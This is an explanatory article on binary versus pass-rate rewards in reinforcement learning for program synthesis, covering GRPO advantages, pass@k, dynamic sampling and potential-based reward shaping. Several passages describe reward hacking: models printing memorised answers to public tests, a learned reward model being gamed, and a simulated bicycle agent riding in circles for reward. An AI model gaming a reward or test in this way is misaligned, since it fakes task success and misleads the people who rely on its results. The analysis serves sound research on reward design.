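# Coarse and fine-grained rewards in reinforcement learning for program synthesis

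## What do coarse and fine-grained rewards for programs look like?

Program synthesis is the task of producing a program from a description of what it should do. Large language models do this from descriptions in ordinary language, and developers train them for it in two phases. In the first phase, the model learns to predict text, much of it source code. In the second phase, reinforcement learning, the model writes programs, a computer runs them, and training makes the model more likely to write the programs that earned a high reward.

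A coarse reward goes only to programs that pass every test. A fine-grained reward also gives credit for partial progress, such as passing some of the tests, compiling, or containing a single good line. Finer rewards often speed up early training, but the programs at the end of training are frequently no better. Much of the research tries to explain why, or to design rewards that also improve the final programs.

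Both coarse and fine-grained rewards depend on running the code. Older methods scored a generated program by comparing its text with a reference solution. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), who introduced OpenAI's Codex model in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, argued against this because so many different programs can do the same job. They also found that BLEU, a standard measure of word overlap, gave heavily overlapping scores to correct and incorrect Codex programs on the problems they plotted.

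### The training loop

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, use a set-up that is a fair model of the rest. They have 3,521 training problems, mostly in the style of programming contests and job interviews, each with its own tests. One training step goes like this:

1. The trainer draws 64 problems.
2. The model writes 16 programs for each problem. It samples with some randomness, so the 16 differ. Each complete attempt is a rollout.
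3. A sandbox runs every program on the tests for its problem and records a pass or a fail for each test.
4. A reward function turns that record into a number.
5. The algorithm compares the 16 numbers for a problem and gives each rollout an advantage, which is how far it scored above or below the others. The update then pushes up the probability of the text in rollouts with a positive advantage and pushes down the rest.

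The trainer throws the programs away and generates new ones with the slightly changed model. A run of 768 steps produces nearly 800,000 programs.

Generated programs run in a sandbox because nobody has read the code beforehand. Chen and colleagues built theirs to stop a program from altering the host machine, reaching sensitive resources or sending data out over the network. A sandbox also has to stop programs that never finish. Li and colleagues limit each program to three times the running time of a reference solution, with a minimum limit of 10 seconds and a maximum of 30. A program that exceeds its limit fails the test, so the reward mildly favors speed even though it has no explicit term for it.

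### Binary and pass-rate rewards

Suppose a problem has m tests. Write s₁ for the result of the first test, 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and so on up to sₘ. The pass-rate reward is the share of tests that the program passes:

R(pass-rate) = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₘ) / m

The binary reward is 1 if that share is exactly 1, and 0 otherwise. Another way to write it is as a product, since a single zero wipes out the whole:

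R(binary) = s₁ × s₂ × … × sₘ

A program that passes every test is a full pass. It earns 1 under both rewards, so the same programs score highest under each. If a program fails any test, the binary reward gives it the minimum, while the fine-grained reward can give it partial credit, meaning any reward above the minimum.

How fine a pass-rate reward is depends on the number of tests per problem. *Beyond Binary* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts the tests in five commonly used training datasets. CodeContests and LeetCodeDataset average 96 and 100 tests per problem, which gives the reward about a hundred possible values. TACO averages 53, but its median is 10, so for half of its problems the reward has at most eleven possible values and each test is worth at least a tenth of the total.

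Wang and colleagues also treat the pass-rate reward as a special case of a reward that gives each test its own weight and sums the weights of the tests passed. Setting all m weights to 1/m gives the pass rate. This equal weighting is a choice, and it makes the tenth easy test count as much as the only test that checks the hard case.

### Two meanings of "fine-grained"

Researchers use "fine-grained" for two properties of a reward. The first is the number of levels in the score. The pass-rate reward is fine-grained in this sense, but it gives one number to a whole program, so it doesn't show which line caused a failure. The second is the unit that receives the score, which can be a single token (the word fragment that a model writes at each step), a line, or one turn in a series of attempts. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which of these parts deserve credit or blame.

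The two properties vary independently. Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, surveyed more than fifty papers, and their examples fill most of the grid:

- CodeRL, an early system from 2022, scores whole programs with graded penalties.
- PPO-Coder scores whole programs too, but adds a measure of structural similarity to a reference solution.
- PRL-Coder scores separate steps of a program.
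- IRCoCo, which completes half-written code, trains a second model to turn a score for the finished text into feedback on each token.

In VeRPO, Wang and colleagues' method, the model gets up to four attempts, or turns, at a problem and sees the test results after each one. Each turn receives its own weighted test score.

| What receives the score | Two possible values | More than two values |
|---|---|---|
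| Whole program | Binary reward | Pass-rate reward; CodeRL's graded penalties; PPO-Coder's tests plus similarity |
| One turn of several | Full pass or not, after each turn | VeRPO's weighted test score |
| Line or step | A right-or-wrong mark on each step | Scores from a process reward model, as in PRL-Coder |
| Token | (rare) | IRCoCo's token feedback |

The rewards further down the table are harder to obtain because tests check complete programs, and their results don't score individual lines or tokens. Those scores must come from another source, often a process reward model, which is a trained model that scores parts of an attempt and can be wrong about them. Masud and colleagues advise using the finest granularity at which the feedback is still trustworthy. This is sensible, but the designer still has to judge whether the feedback is trustworthy, which is the hard part.

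*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training models to solve mathematics problems, shows how the two kinds of reward affect the training update. With outcome supervision, the single reward comes at the end and every token in the attempt receives the same advantage, so the update makes a correct line in a failed program less likely along with the mistake. With process supervision, a process reward model scores each step, the algorithm normalises those scores, and each token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from its step onwards. If three steps have normalised scores of +1.0, −0.5 and +0.2, the tokens in the first step receive +0.7, those in the second −0.3 and those in the third +0.2.

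### From rewards to advantages

Whether training makes a program more likely depends on how its reward compares with the expected score. A score of 0.8 is good if other attempts scored 0.3, but poor if they scored 1. Older methods trained a second network, often about as large as the model itself, to predict the expected score. Group-relative training drops that network and compares each attempt with others for the same problem.

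The best-known version is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced. For a group of G programs with rewards R₁ to R_G, the advantage of program i is

A(GRPO) = (Rᵢ − mean of all G rewards) / (standard deviation of all G rewards)

RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out) compares each program with the average of the others and does not divide:

A(RLOO) = Rᵢ − (mean of the other G − 1 rewards)

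Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, argued for using RLOO on language models. RLOO leaves each program out of its own baseline, so the baseline does not depend on the program being scored and the estimate of the update stays unbiased. In practice, this differs little from subtracting the mean of the whole group. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give a two-line proof that subtracting the mean of a group of G programs yields exactly (G − 1)/G times the RLOO advantage. In a group of four, every program gets three quarters of its RLOO advantage, and a change in the learning rate can make up for the difference.

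The main difference between the two methods is the division by the standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards in a group vary. If all the rewards are equal, the standard deviation and every advantage are zero, so the group contributes nothing to the update.

When the rewards in a group differ, dividing by their standard deviation changes how much each problem counts. For binary rewards, Bay and Yearick show that the update for a problem points from the failed programs towards the successful ones, multiplied by the standard deviation in GRPO and by its square without the division. In groups of 16, the standard deviation is 0.5 for a problem on which 8 programs succeed and 0.24 for one on which a single program succeeds. The first problem's multiplier is more than four times the second's without the division, and about twice the second's with it. The division therefore gives very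 easy and very hard problems more weight relative to the rest. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) calls this a difficulty bias and proposes Dr. GRPO, a variant without the division. Whether the extra weight on hard problems is a defect depends on the goal of training.

With graded rewards, dividing by the standard deviation can also make a small difference in reward count as much as a large one. Suppose seven of eight programs pass 80 out of 100 tests and the eighth passes 81. The eighth program's reward is only 0.01 higher, but the standard deviation is also tiny, so GRPO gives it an advantage of about +2.65. Under the binary reward, GRPO would give the same advantage to the only program in a group of eight that passed every test.

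Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, which is about film and book recommendations. In groups of eight whose rewards are not all equal, the division scales binary rewards by a factor that varies at most about 1.5-fold between groups. With fractional rewards, it can enlarge the smallest possible difference to full size. They present this result as a worst case, because one of their runs with fractional rewards diverged but another trained without trouble once they controlled the length of the output. The same algebra applies to programs, but how often real groups of programs come that close to a tie is a separate question.

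### Four programs and ten tests

The table shows how the choice of reward changes the update when a model writes four programs for a problem with ten tests, and the programs pass 10, 8, 8 and 0 of them. It lists the advantages after subtracting the group mean, and then after also dividing by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does.

| Tests passed | Binary: minus mean | Binary: GRPO | Pass-rate: minus mean | Pass-rate: GRPO |
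|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | +0.75 | +1.73 | +0.35 | +0.91 |
| 8 | −0.25 | −0.58 | +0.15 | +0.39 |
| 8 | −0.25 | −0.58 | +0.15 | +0.39 |
| 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 | −0.65 | −1.69 |

(For RLOO, multiply the "minus mean" columns by 4/3.)

Under the binary reward, training makes only the correct program more likely, and a program that fails two tests gets the same advantage as one that fails all ten. Under the pass-rate reward, two wrong programs also have positive advantages, so training reinforces them too. The correct program still has the largest advantage, but it is about half as large as under the binary reward. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the sizes of these advantages but not their signs.

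Those two wrong programs have positive advantages because of the other programs in their group. If the program that passed nothing were replaced by a second one that passed all 10 tests, the group would pass 10, 10, 8 and 8. The mean reward would rise to 0.9, and the same two programs would each have an advantage of −0.1. Partial credit therefore tends to reinforce wrong programs when the group scores poorly, which happens mostly early in training or on hard problems.

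Now suppose the four programs pass 9, 5, 5 and 1 tests. The binary reward is 0 for all of them, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem. The pass-rate reward gives advantages of +0.4, 0, 0 and −0.4, so the model can still learn. This is the simplest argument for partial credit, but it assumes that the program passing nine tests is a better starting point for a correct solution than the program passing one. The program passing nine might have a single mistake in an edge case, or it might use a method that can never pass the tenth test, and its advantage is +0.4 in both cases.

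### How researchers judge the trained model

Whatever reward they train with, researchers usually judge the result by full passes alone. The standard measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled programs is a full pass. Drawing just k programs and checking them gives a noisy estimate, so Chen and colleagues draw a larger number n, count the c that pass every test, and compute

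pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the chance that a random choice of k programs contains only failures. With 16 samples and 4 full passes, pass@1 is 0.25 and pass@4 is about 0.73. The more obvious formula, 1 − (1 − 0.25)⁴, gives 0.68, and its estimates are too low on average.

Pass@1 measures how reliable a single attempt is, while pass@k for a large k measures how many problems the model can solve given enough tries. The two can differ widely. Codex solved 28.8% of its test problems with one sample each and 70.2% with a hundred. A change to the reward can raise one figure and lower the other, so the value of k matters when comparing rewards.

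Researchers have occasionally also used the share of tests passed as an evaluation measure. "Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS", which introduced a collection of coding problems in 2021, reported it because so few programs passed every test that the share of fully correct programs was too noisy to compare models. Chen and colleagues chose not to use it. Evaluation has mostly stayed binary since, so a model trained with partial credit is usually evaluated without it.

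A handful of benchmarks come up again and again in the comparisons:

- **HumanEval+** has the 164 short, hand-written Python problems of Chen and colleagues' HumanEval, with about 80 times as many tests. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) produced the extra tests by asking a language model for inputs and then mutating them, and they exposed many wrong programs that the original tests, fewer than eight per problem on average, had let through.
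- **MBPP+** does the same for MBPP, a set of entry-level Python problems with three tests each; *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts the increase at about 35 times.
- **LiveCodeBench** collects problems from the contest and practice sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces and keeps adding new ones, so that researchers can test a model on problems published after its training data; the release that Li, Liu and colleagues use has 1,055 problems, from May 2023 to April 2025.
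- **Codeforces-based sets** such as CodeElo draw only on that site's contests, which are usually harder and set strict time limits.
- **SWE-bench Verified** consists of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects, screened by human reviewers, and the model has to find and edit the right files in an existing codebase until the project's own tests pass.

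## When does an all-or-nothing reward work, and when does it teach nothing?

An all-or-nothing reward works when a model solves a problem on some attempts and fails on others. The model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail or all succeed. Developers who use these rewards therefore put much of their effort into choosing training problems and a starting model that make mixed results common.

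### The case for the binary reward

The main argument for the binary reward is that it matches exactly what the developer wants. SWE-bench Verified counts an issue as resolved only if every test passes. *SWE-Master* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same condition as the reward for a model that fixes issues in existing codebases, with a discount for attempts that run out of time or steps. Some of the tests fail until the model fixes the bug, and the others already pass and must keep passing. If an issue has 5 tests of the first kind and 95 of the second, a model that changed nothing would get 0.95 under a pass-rate reward but 0 under the binary reward.

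The binary reward also has nothing to tune, whereas the designer of a graded reward must decide how much each test is worth and can get this wrong. GRPO rescales the rewards, so even the two values of a binary reward don't matter. Nous Research trained *NousCoder-14B*, a model for programming contests, with +1 for a full pass and −1 for anything else, which gives the same advantages as 1 and 0.

An all-or-nothing reward can also take less computation, because testing can stop at the first failure, while a pass-rate reward needs the result of every test. Nous Research considered running the three to five hardest tests first and skipping the rest if one failed, but the overhead of starting a separate container for each test outweighed the saving.

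Several developers also use all-or-nothing rewards to prevent reward hacking, which means obtaining reward without doing the task. When Luo, Tan and colleagues trained the contest-programming model DeepCoder (2025), a program earned a reward only if it passed all the tests sampled for its problem within a time limit. According to VentureBeat's *DeepCoder delivers top coding performance in efficient 14B open model*, this keeps the model from learning tricks such as printing memorised answers to public tests, or handling simple edge cases and ignoring the core problem. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses a strict binary reward "to avoid potential reward hacking". These statements explain the design but don't measure its effect, so they don't establish that a pass-rate reward would have led to more hacking.

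*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) makes a different argument, against learned reward models, which DeepSeek found easy to hack in large-scale training and compute-intensive to retrain. In one experiment, the score from a learned model of helpfulness kept rising while results on Codeforces problems fell. To train its R1 reasoning models on mathematics, DeepSeek instead gave a reward of 1 for a matching answer and 0 otherwise, and for code it ran programs against a suite of tests. These problems with learned reward models are a good reason to prefer tests, but they don't favor either an all-or-nothing reward or a pass-rate reward, since both can be computed from tests.

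A binary reward is only as reliable as its tests, and a wrong test distorts it more than it distorts a pass-rate reward. If one test in a suite of 100 is wrong, every correct program gets a binary reward of 0 but a pass-rate reward of 0.99. Luo and colleagues found that some popular training sets had missing or flawed tests, which produced "null or misleading reward signals". They kept only the problems whose official solutions passed every test.

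### How often a group carries a signal

Let p be the probability that one attempt at a problem is a full pass, and suppose that the N attempts in a group are independent. All of them fail with probability (1 − p)^N, and all of them pass with probability p^N. In every other case the group contains both passes and failures, so

P(informative group) = 1 − (1 − p)^N − p^N

| Chance of a full pass (p) | N = 4 | N = 8 | N = 16 | N = 64 |
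|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88% | 99% | >99.9% | >99.9% |
| 0.1 | 34% | 57% | 81% | 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 3.9% | 7.7% | 15% | 47% |
| 0.001 | 0.4% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 6.2% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Song and colleagues use groups of 4, Nous Research uses groups of 8, and DeepSeek uses groups of 16. The formula is symmetrical between success and failure, so a problem the model solves 99% of the time is as uninformative as one it solves 1% of the time.

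A rare success produces a large update. A single full pass in a group of 16 gets a GRPO advantage of +3.87, against −0.26 for each failure. But at p = 0.001, the model would have to be given the same problem about 63 times, and write about 1,000 programs for it, before one group contained a pass, whereas DeepSeek's main run went through its training questions 1.6 times.

In a real training set, p differs from problem to problem. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open eight-billion-parameter model, with ten rollouts per problem and up to four turns per rollout. They measured the share of groups with no signal. Under the binary reward, this share was typically between 60% and 70%. Under their own weighted test score, it stayed below 25% for most of training.

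If all the problems had been equally hard, a share of 60% to 70% would mean that the model succeeded on only 3.5% to 5% of its rollouts (or on more than 95%). It is more likely that the model nearly always solves some problems and almost never solves others. When Song and colleagues ran two strong models 3 to 12 times on each of thousands of software issues, the models solved most issues either every time or never.

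Reducing the share of silent groups does not by itself make a reward better. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the plain pass-rate reward also reduced that share substantially, but it could leave the model with lower final scores than the binary reward.

### An olympiad with partial credit, and a reward without it

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is a programming contest for school students with six problems, each worth 100 points. Each problem has subtasks with different limits on the input, and a program earns points for each subtask it solves, so a correct but slow program still earns some points. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) trained NVIDIA models for this contest but chose a binary reward instead of partial credit.

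Their smaller model, Nemotron-3-Nano-CC, has 30 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned it for three passes over 1.2 million worked solutions from a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Then they trained it with GRPO on 2,847 problems, sampling 16 programs for each of 64 problems per step. A program got a reward of 1 for full credit under the olympiad's rules and 0 for partial credit or none.

Some of the training items, however, were single subtasks, which are easier versions of the full problems. The reward was still binary, but a program could earn all of it by solving just one subtask.

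| Stage | IOI 2025 (share of points) | ICPC 2025 (problems solved) | LiveCodeBench Pro (problems solved) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 21.7% | 16.9% | 17.6% |
| After fine-tuning | 46.7% | 47.3% | 70.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 48.5% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

(One program per problem. ICPC is a contest for university teams that gives no partial credit, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of contest problems up to olympiad level.)

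Fine-tuning gave most of the gain. Reinforcement learning added 1.8 percentage points on the IOI, or 11 points out of 600. Without fine-tuning, 30 steps of reinforcement learning raised the starting model's IOI score from 21.7% to 24.9%.

Ficek and colleagues suggest two reasons for the modest gains. Fine-tuning had already made the model strong, and only groups with mixed results give a signal. Each attempt could also run to 255,000 tokens with a single reward at the end, which makes credit assignment hard. Both reasons are plausible, but they didn't compare this run with one that rewarded subtask points, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the reward from other causes. The run was also short. They kept the model from step 39, when training had drawn fewer than 2,500 problems, less than one pass through the set. The fine-tuned model was also already fairly close to its teacher,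 which scores 55.3% on the same olympiad.

The team's larger model, Nemotron-3-Ultra-CC, scored 535.4 out of 600 on the IOI 2026 problems during the contest, under the contestants' time and submission limits. The best human scored 498.27. This model had no code-specific reinforcement learning because the team lacked the computing budget to run it at that size. However, it started from a checkpoint that NVIDIA had already trained with reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Its score is therefore not evidence that a binary reward for programs works at the top level of competition.

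The system did use the olympiad's partial credit at the contest. It generated at least 200 programs per problem in each of five rounds, submitted ten, and put the resulting subtask scores into the prompt for the next round. On ICPC problems, where the judges return only a pass or a fail, the same procedure stopped improving sooner. Ficek and colleagues suggest that binary feedback carries less information for refining a solution. This finding concerns feedback in a prompt and may not apply to rewards in training.

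### Getting more informative groups without changing the reward

*DAPO* (2025) introduced dynamic sampling, the most widely used remedy. The trainer draws more problems than it needs, throws out every group whose attempts all succeeded or all failed, and keeps drawing until the batch is full. The DAPO run reached the same performance faster with dynamic sampling, but the method requires generating more samples. *Confucius3-Math* (2025), which describes a model for school mathematics, reported up to three to nine times as many samples per batch.

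Dynamic sampling replaces a hard problem instead of extracting a signal from it. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) makes this objection and points out that, with a fixed group size, dynamic sampling nearly always discards the hard problems, which tilts training towards medium difficulty. If p is zero, the trainer generates a full group of attempts each time the problem comes up and then discards them all.

Gan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Hard Prompts*, raise a second objection, based on mathematics problems. They prove that dynamic sampling multiplies the average penalty on a wrong answer by 1 / (1 − (1 − p)^(N − 1)) and the average bonus for a right one by 1 / (1 − p^(N − 1)), where p is the chance that an answer is right and N is the number of answers sampled per problem. With N = 16 and p = 0.1, the penalty grows by a factor of 1.26 and the bonus barely changes. At p = 0.01, the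 penalty factor rises to about 7. They conclude that on hard problems the model learns to avoid its wrong answers instead of repeating its rare right ones.

The formulas are correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them alone. Wrong answers in an all-wrong group have an advantage of zero, so removing those groups raises the average penalty without changing the advantage of any remaining answer. Within each remaining group, the positive and negative advantages still sum to zero. Whatever the reason, Gan and colleagues' remedy did help. They doubled the advantage of right answers on problems the model solved in fewer than half its attempts, and average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks was about five points higher than with the best of the three standard methods they compared.

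Agentica's *DeepCoder 14B Preview* avoided dynamic sampling because of its running time and instead filtered part of its problem set by difficulty before training. Such filtering can save a lot of time. Nous Research trained on the same 24,000 problems and found that its starting model solved around 10,000 of them on every attempt. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* removed every problem that another strong model solved in all eight attempts, which left only 3,500.

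Such a filter goes out of date as the model improves, so Nous Research suggests also removing problems during training once the model has mastered them. Removing problems that the model never solves saves computing time but teaches the model nothing about them. It can also remove problems that are hard but solvable, because at a success rate of p = 0.01, a group of 16 attempts contains no success 85% of the time.

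**Larger groups.** *Nemotron-Cascade 2* raised the number of attempts per problem to 16 to catch more of the rare successes on very hard problems. Each step then required checking 2,048 programs, which took about seven minutes on 384 processor cores. Harder problems need far larger groups. For a 50% chance of at least one success, a group needs 69 attempts when the success rate p is 0.01 and 693 when it is 0.001. *Reinforce-Ada* gives larger groups only to harder problems. Neither approach helps when p = 0, because every attempt fails.

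**Curricula.** A curriculum orders the problems so that practice on easier ones raises p on the harder ones. In *DRIVE* (2025), the first stage covers a large and varied pool of contest problems with a moderate number of attempts per problem, and the second concentrates on the hardest problems with many attempts. This can raise p above 0 on a hard problem, but only if what the model learned on the easier problems transfers. If it doesn't, the many attempts at that problem in the second stage all fail.

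Supervised fine-tuning can raise p from zero more directly, because it shows the model correct solutions that it would not have found. Song and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which resolves 6.2% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified. After fine-tuning on successful attempts by two stronger models, it resolved 57.8%, and reinforcement learning with the binary reward raised this to 61.4%. If every issue were equally hard, a group of four attempts would be informative, meaning it contained both successes and failures, about 23% of the time before fine-tuning and 86% after it. Any spread in difficulty lowers both figures.

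A model that already succeeds often enough can skip fine-tuning. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the first version of R1, by reinforcement learning alone, and its accuracy on the 2024 AIME mathematics exam rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. That run lasted 10,400 steps, so the small gain that Ficek and colleagues got from 30 steps without fine-tuning is weak evidence of what a longer run would have achieved.

Fine-tuning on a teacher's solutions is limited to the problems the teacher can solve. Song and colleagues had no successful attempts to copy for the issues that their two stronger models never solved, and they left those issues out. When neither the model nor its teacher can solve a problem, the binary reward stays at zero, and the attempts can be distinguished only by which tests they pass.

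## Can intermediate reward be added without changing the goal?

Developers can add intermediate reward without changing the goal, but only in a particular form, which the share of tests passed does not have. Reward shaping means adding or grading rewards to guide learning towards a goal that the final reward alone defines. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) identifies which additions leave the goal unchanged in any task that an agent carries out in steps.

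### The bicycle and the theorem

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal but didn't penalise it for driving away. The agent learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because it earned reward while heading towards the goal and received no penalty for the rest of each lap.

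*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides on the theorem, gives a numerical example. Each step gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. If every step in the right direction also gets a bonus of 3, a step forward and a step back together give 2 − 1 = +1, so an agent with unlimited time does better by stepping back and forth forever than by collecting the 100. Subtracting 3 for every step back fixes this, because the two steps then total −2, as they did without the bonus.

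Ng and colleagues' theorem generalises this remedy. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. Whenever the agent moves from s to s′, add

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to its reward. Here γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that shrinks a reward for each step it lies in the future. Ng and colleagues proved that this addition preserves the optimal policies (a policy is a rule for choosing actions, and here the language model is the policy). The potential can be any function, even a poor guide to the task. They also proved a converse: any other addition may make a worse policy optimal, unless one assumes more about the task.

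A short calculation shows why it works. Over an attempt that passes through states s₀, s₁, …, s_N, the discounted additions are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γ^(N−1)[γΦ(s_N) − Φ(s_(N−1))] = γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the first and last potentials remain. The agent can't change where it starts, so if the final potential is zero, shaping changes the total reward of every attempt from the same start by the same amount, −Φ(s₀). This preserves the ranking of policies, and a policy that is nearly optimal under the shaped reward is also nearly optimal under the original one.

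The condition on the final state is easy to overlook. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two possible endings. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With shaping, the first is worth 1,000γ and the second 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the ending with no reward whenever γ is above about 0.1. Setting the potential to zero wherever an attempt stops, including when it runs out of time, prevents this because the last step then subtracts all the potential the attempt has accumulated.

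### Shaping a program as the model writes it

When a language model writes a program, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and each action adds the next token. An attempt stops when the model ends its text or reaches the length limit, and the potential must be zero in both cases. *Length Value Model* (2026) describes this construction for generated text, using a potential based on how much more text the model is expected to write, but doesn't train a model with the construction.

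Suppose the potential is the estimated chance that the finished program will be a full pass, and γ = 1. Two programs for the same prompt start at 0.2, and both rise to 0.5 after a sensible plan. A correct main loop then raises the first program's potential to 0.9, while a mistake in the second program's main loop lowers its potential to 0.1. Both potentials drop to zero at the end.

| | Plan | Main loop | Rest of program | Total shaping | Binary reward | Sum |
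|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First program | +0.3 | +0.4 | −0.9 | −0.2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Second program | +0.3 | −0.4 | −0.1 | −0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |

The shaping terms differ from stage to stage but sum to −0.2 for both programs. Subtracting the group mean gives advantages of +0.5 and −0.5, the same as without shaping. Shaping still has no effect after GRPO divides by the standard deviation, because adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change their spread.

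Potential-based shaping therefore has no effect when training compares whole rollouts. This includes GRPO when the only reward comes at the end, since all tokens in a rollout then share one advantage. Shaping can matter only if training assigns separate credit to tokens, lines or turns.

Even then, shaping may matter less than one would expect. A common way to give separate credit is to score each part of an attempt by all the reward that comes after it. With shaping, the second program's plan, loop and remainder in the example score −0.2, −0.5 and −0.1, instead of 0 each. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015) shows that shaping has subtracted the potential Φ(s) from the score at each state s. Subtracting such a baseline leaves the average update unchanged, but a good potential makes the update less noisy, which can speed up learning.

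The direction changes when the trainer also discounts later rewards more steeply. In the extreme case, each part receives only its own shaping term and any reward paid at that moment. The plan then scores +0.3 in both programs and the faulty loop scores −0.4, so the update discourages the mistake without discouraging the plan before it, which is what developers want from credit assignment. However, the accuracy of the scores now depends on the potential, and a wrong estimate biases the update.

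Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, encountered this limit with mathematics problems. They reward each reasoning step by how much it changes the chance of reaching the right answer. If they measure that chance for the model in training, the update is equivalent to using the final reward alone, because standard training already computes the same quantity. They therefore measure it for a different model, the prover. The prover must be neither too strong nor too weak, because a very strong one succeeds from almost any step and a very weak one from almost none, so their success rates don't distinguish good steps from bad.

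With these step rewards, training needed five to six times fewer samples than with a reward for the outcome alone, and accuracy was more than 6% higher. Setlur and colleagues credit each step only with its own progress. If they had added up the progress over the rest of the attempt, the sum would have equaled the final result minus a baseline. So the gain comes from an update that the 1999 theorem doesn't cover. The same trade-off applies to methods that build potentials from tests in the middle of an attempt, as *SWE-MILE* (2026) does for agents that repair software.

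Sources disagree about whether the potential may change during training. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on a result that the guarantee still holds when the potential changes, while *Length Value Model* recommends freezing the potential because the standard guarantee does not directly apply to a changing one. The sum above may reconcile them, since its terms cancel if the number added on entering a state equals the number subtracted on leaving it. A trainer that scores each batch with one version of the potential meets this condition, even if it updates the potential before the next batch.

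### Why a pass rate is not potential-based

The pass-rate reward equals the binary reward plus a bonus for programs that fail at least one test. A program that passes 8 of 10 tests gets a bonus of 0.8, and a program that passes none gets 0. Potential-based shaping cannot produce this bonus, because with γ = 1 and a final potential of zero, it adds the same total to every program for a given prompt.

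The model gets the bonus only once, at the end, so it can't collect it repeatedly as the bicycle agent did. But *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that a one-time bonus can still change which attempts training reinforces most.

Rewarding improvement in the pass rate instead of the pass rate itself doesn't necessarily preserve the goal. *COBALT* (2026), a method for writing programs over several turns, includes a reward of 0.1 times the difference between a new program's pass rate and the best earlier one. When training compares several new programs that continue the same history, the best earlier pass rate is the same for all of them and cancels, leaving a tenth of the new program's pass rate. The term resembles a difference of potentials, but the designer would have to subtract the accumulated reward at the end to make it potential-based.

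### Two policies that the rewards rank in opposite orders

Suppose policy A solves a problem 30% of the time and otherwise writes a program that passes no tests. Policy B always writes a program that passes 80% of the tests, so it never solves the problem.

| | Average pass-rate reward | Average binary reward |
|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Policy B | 0.80 | 0 |

The pass-rate reward ranks B above A, although a user who needs a working program should choose A. The two rewards never rank two individual programs for the same problem in opposite orders, because a full pass always has the highest pass rate. They can disagree only when averaged over a policy's successes and failures on one problem, or over many problems. For example, a model that solves three problems out of ten and passes no tests on the rest has the same averages as A.

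Suppose a model uses A's approach for ten programs and B's for another ten, and the results match the averages. Three of A's programs pass every test and seven pass none, while each of B's passes 80%. The mean pass rate is 0.55, so the advantages before any division are +0.45, −0.55 and +0.25 respectively. They total −2.5 for A and +2.5 for B, which pushes the model towards B's approach. Under the binary reward, the totals are +1.5 for A and −1.5 for B, so the same programs push it towards A's.

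The three full passes still have the largest advantage under the pass-rate reward, so the model may also get better at carrying out A. Once A succeeds more than 80% of the time, it also has the higher average pass-rate reward. But the model may stop using A before reaching that success rate.

Programs like B's turn up in training. In one problem that Li and colleagues describe, the program must compute, for each entry of a matrix, the product of all the other entries, modulo 12,345. One generated program used division on very large integers and passed 84% of the tests before running out of time. It could receive a higher advantage than a flawed program that was closer to a correct solution.

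Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two rewards "hackable" if they rank at least one pair of policies in opposite orders, as here. They prove that, once policies may choose actions at random, every pair of rewards is hackable unless one is constant or both rank all policies identically. This deliberately strict definition establishes that one reward can rise while the other falls, but does not establish how often this will happen in training.

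### A shared optimum and its limits

If the model can write a program that passes every test for each problem, the pass-rate and binary rewards still have the same optimal policies, even though the difference between them is not potential-based. A policy that always writes such programs averages 1 under both rewards, and any policy that sometimes fails a test averages less than 1 under both.

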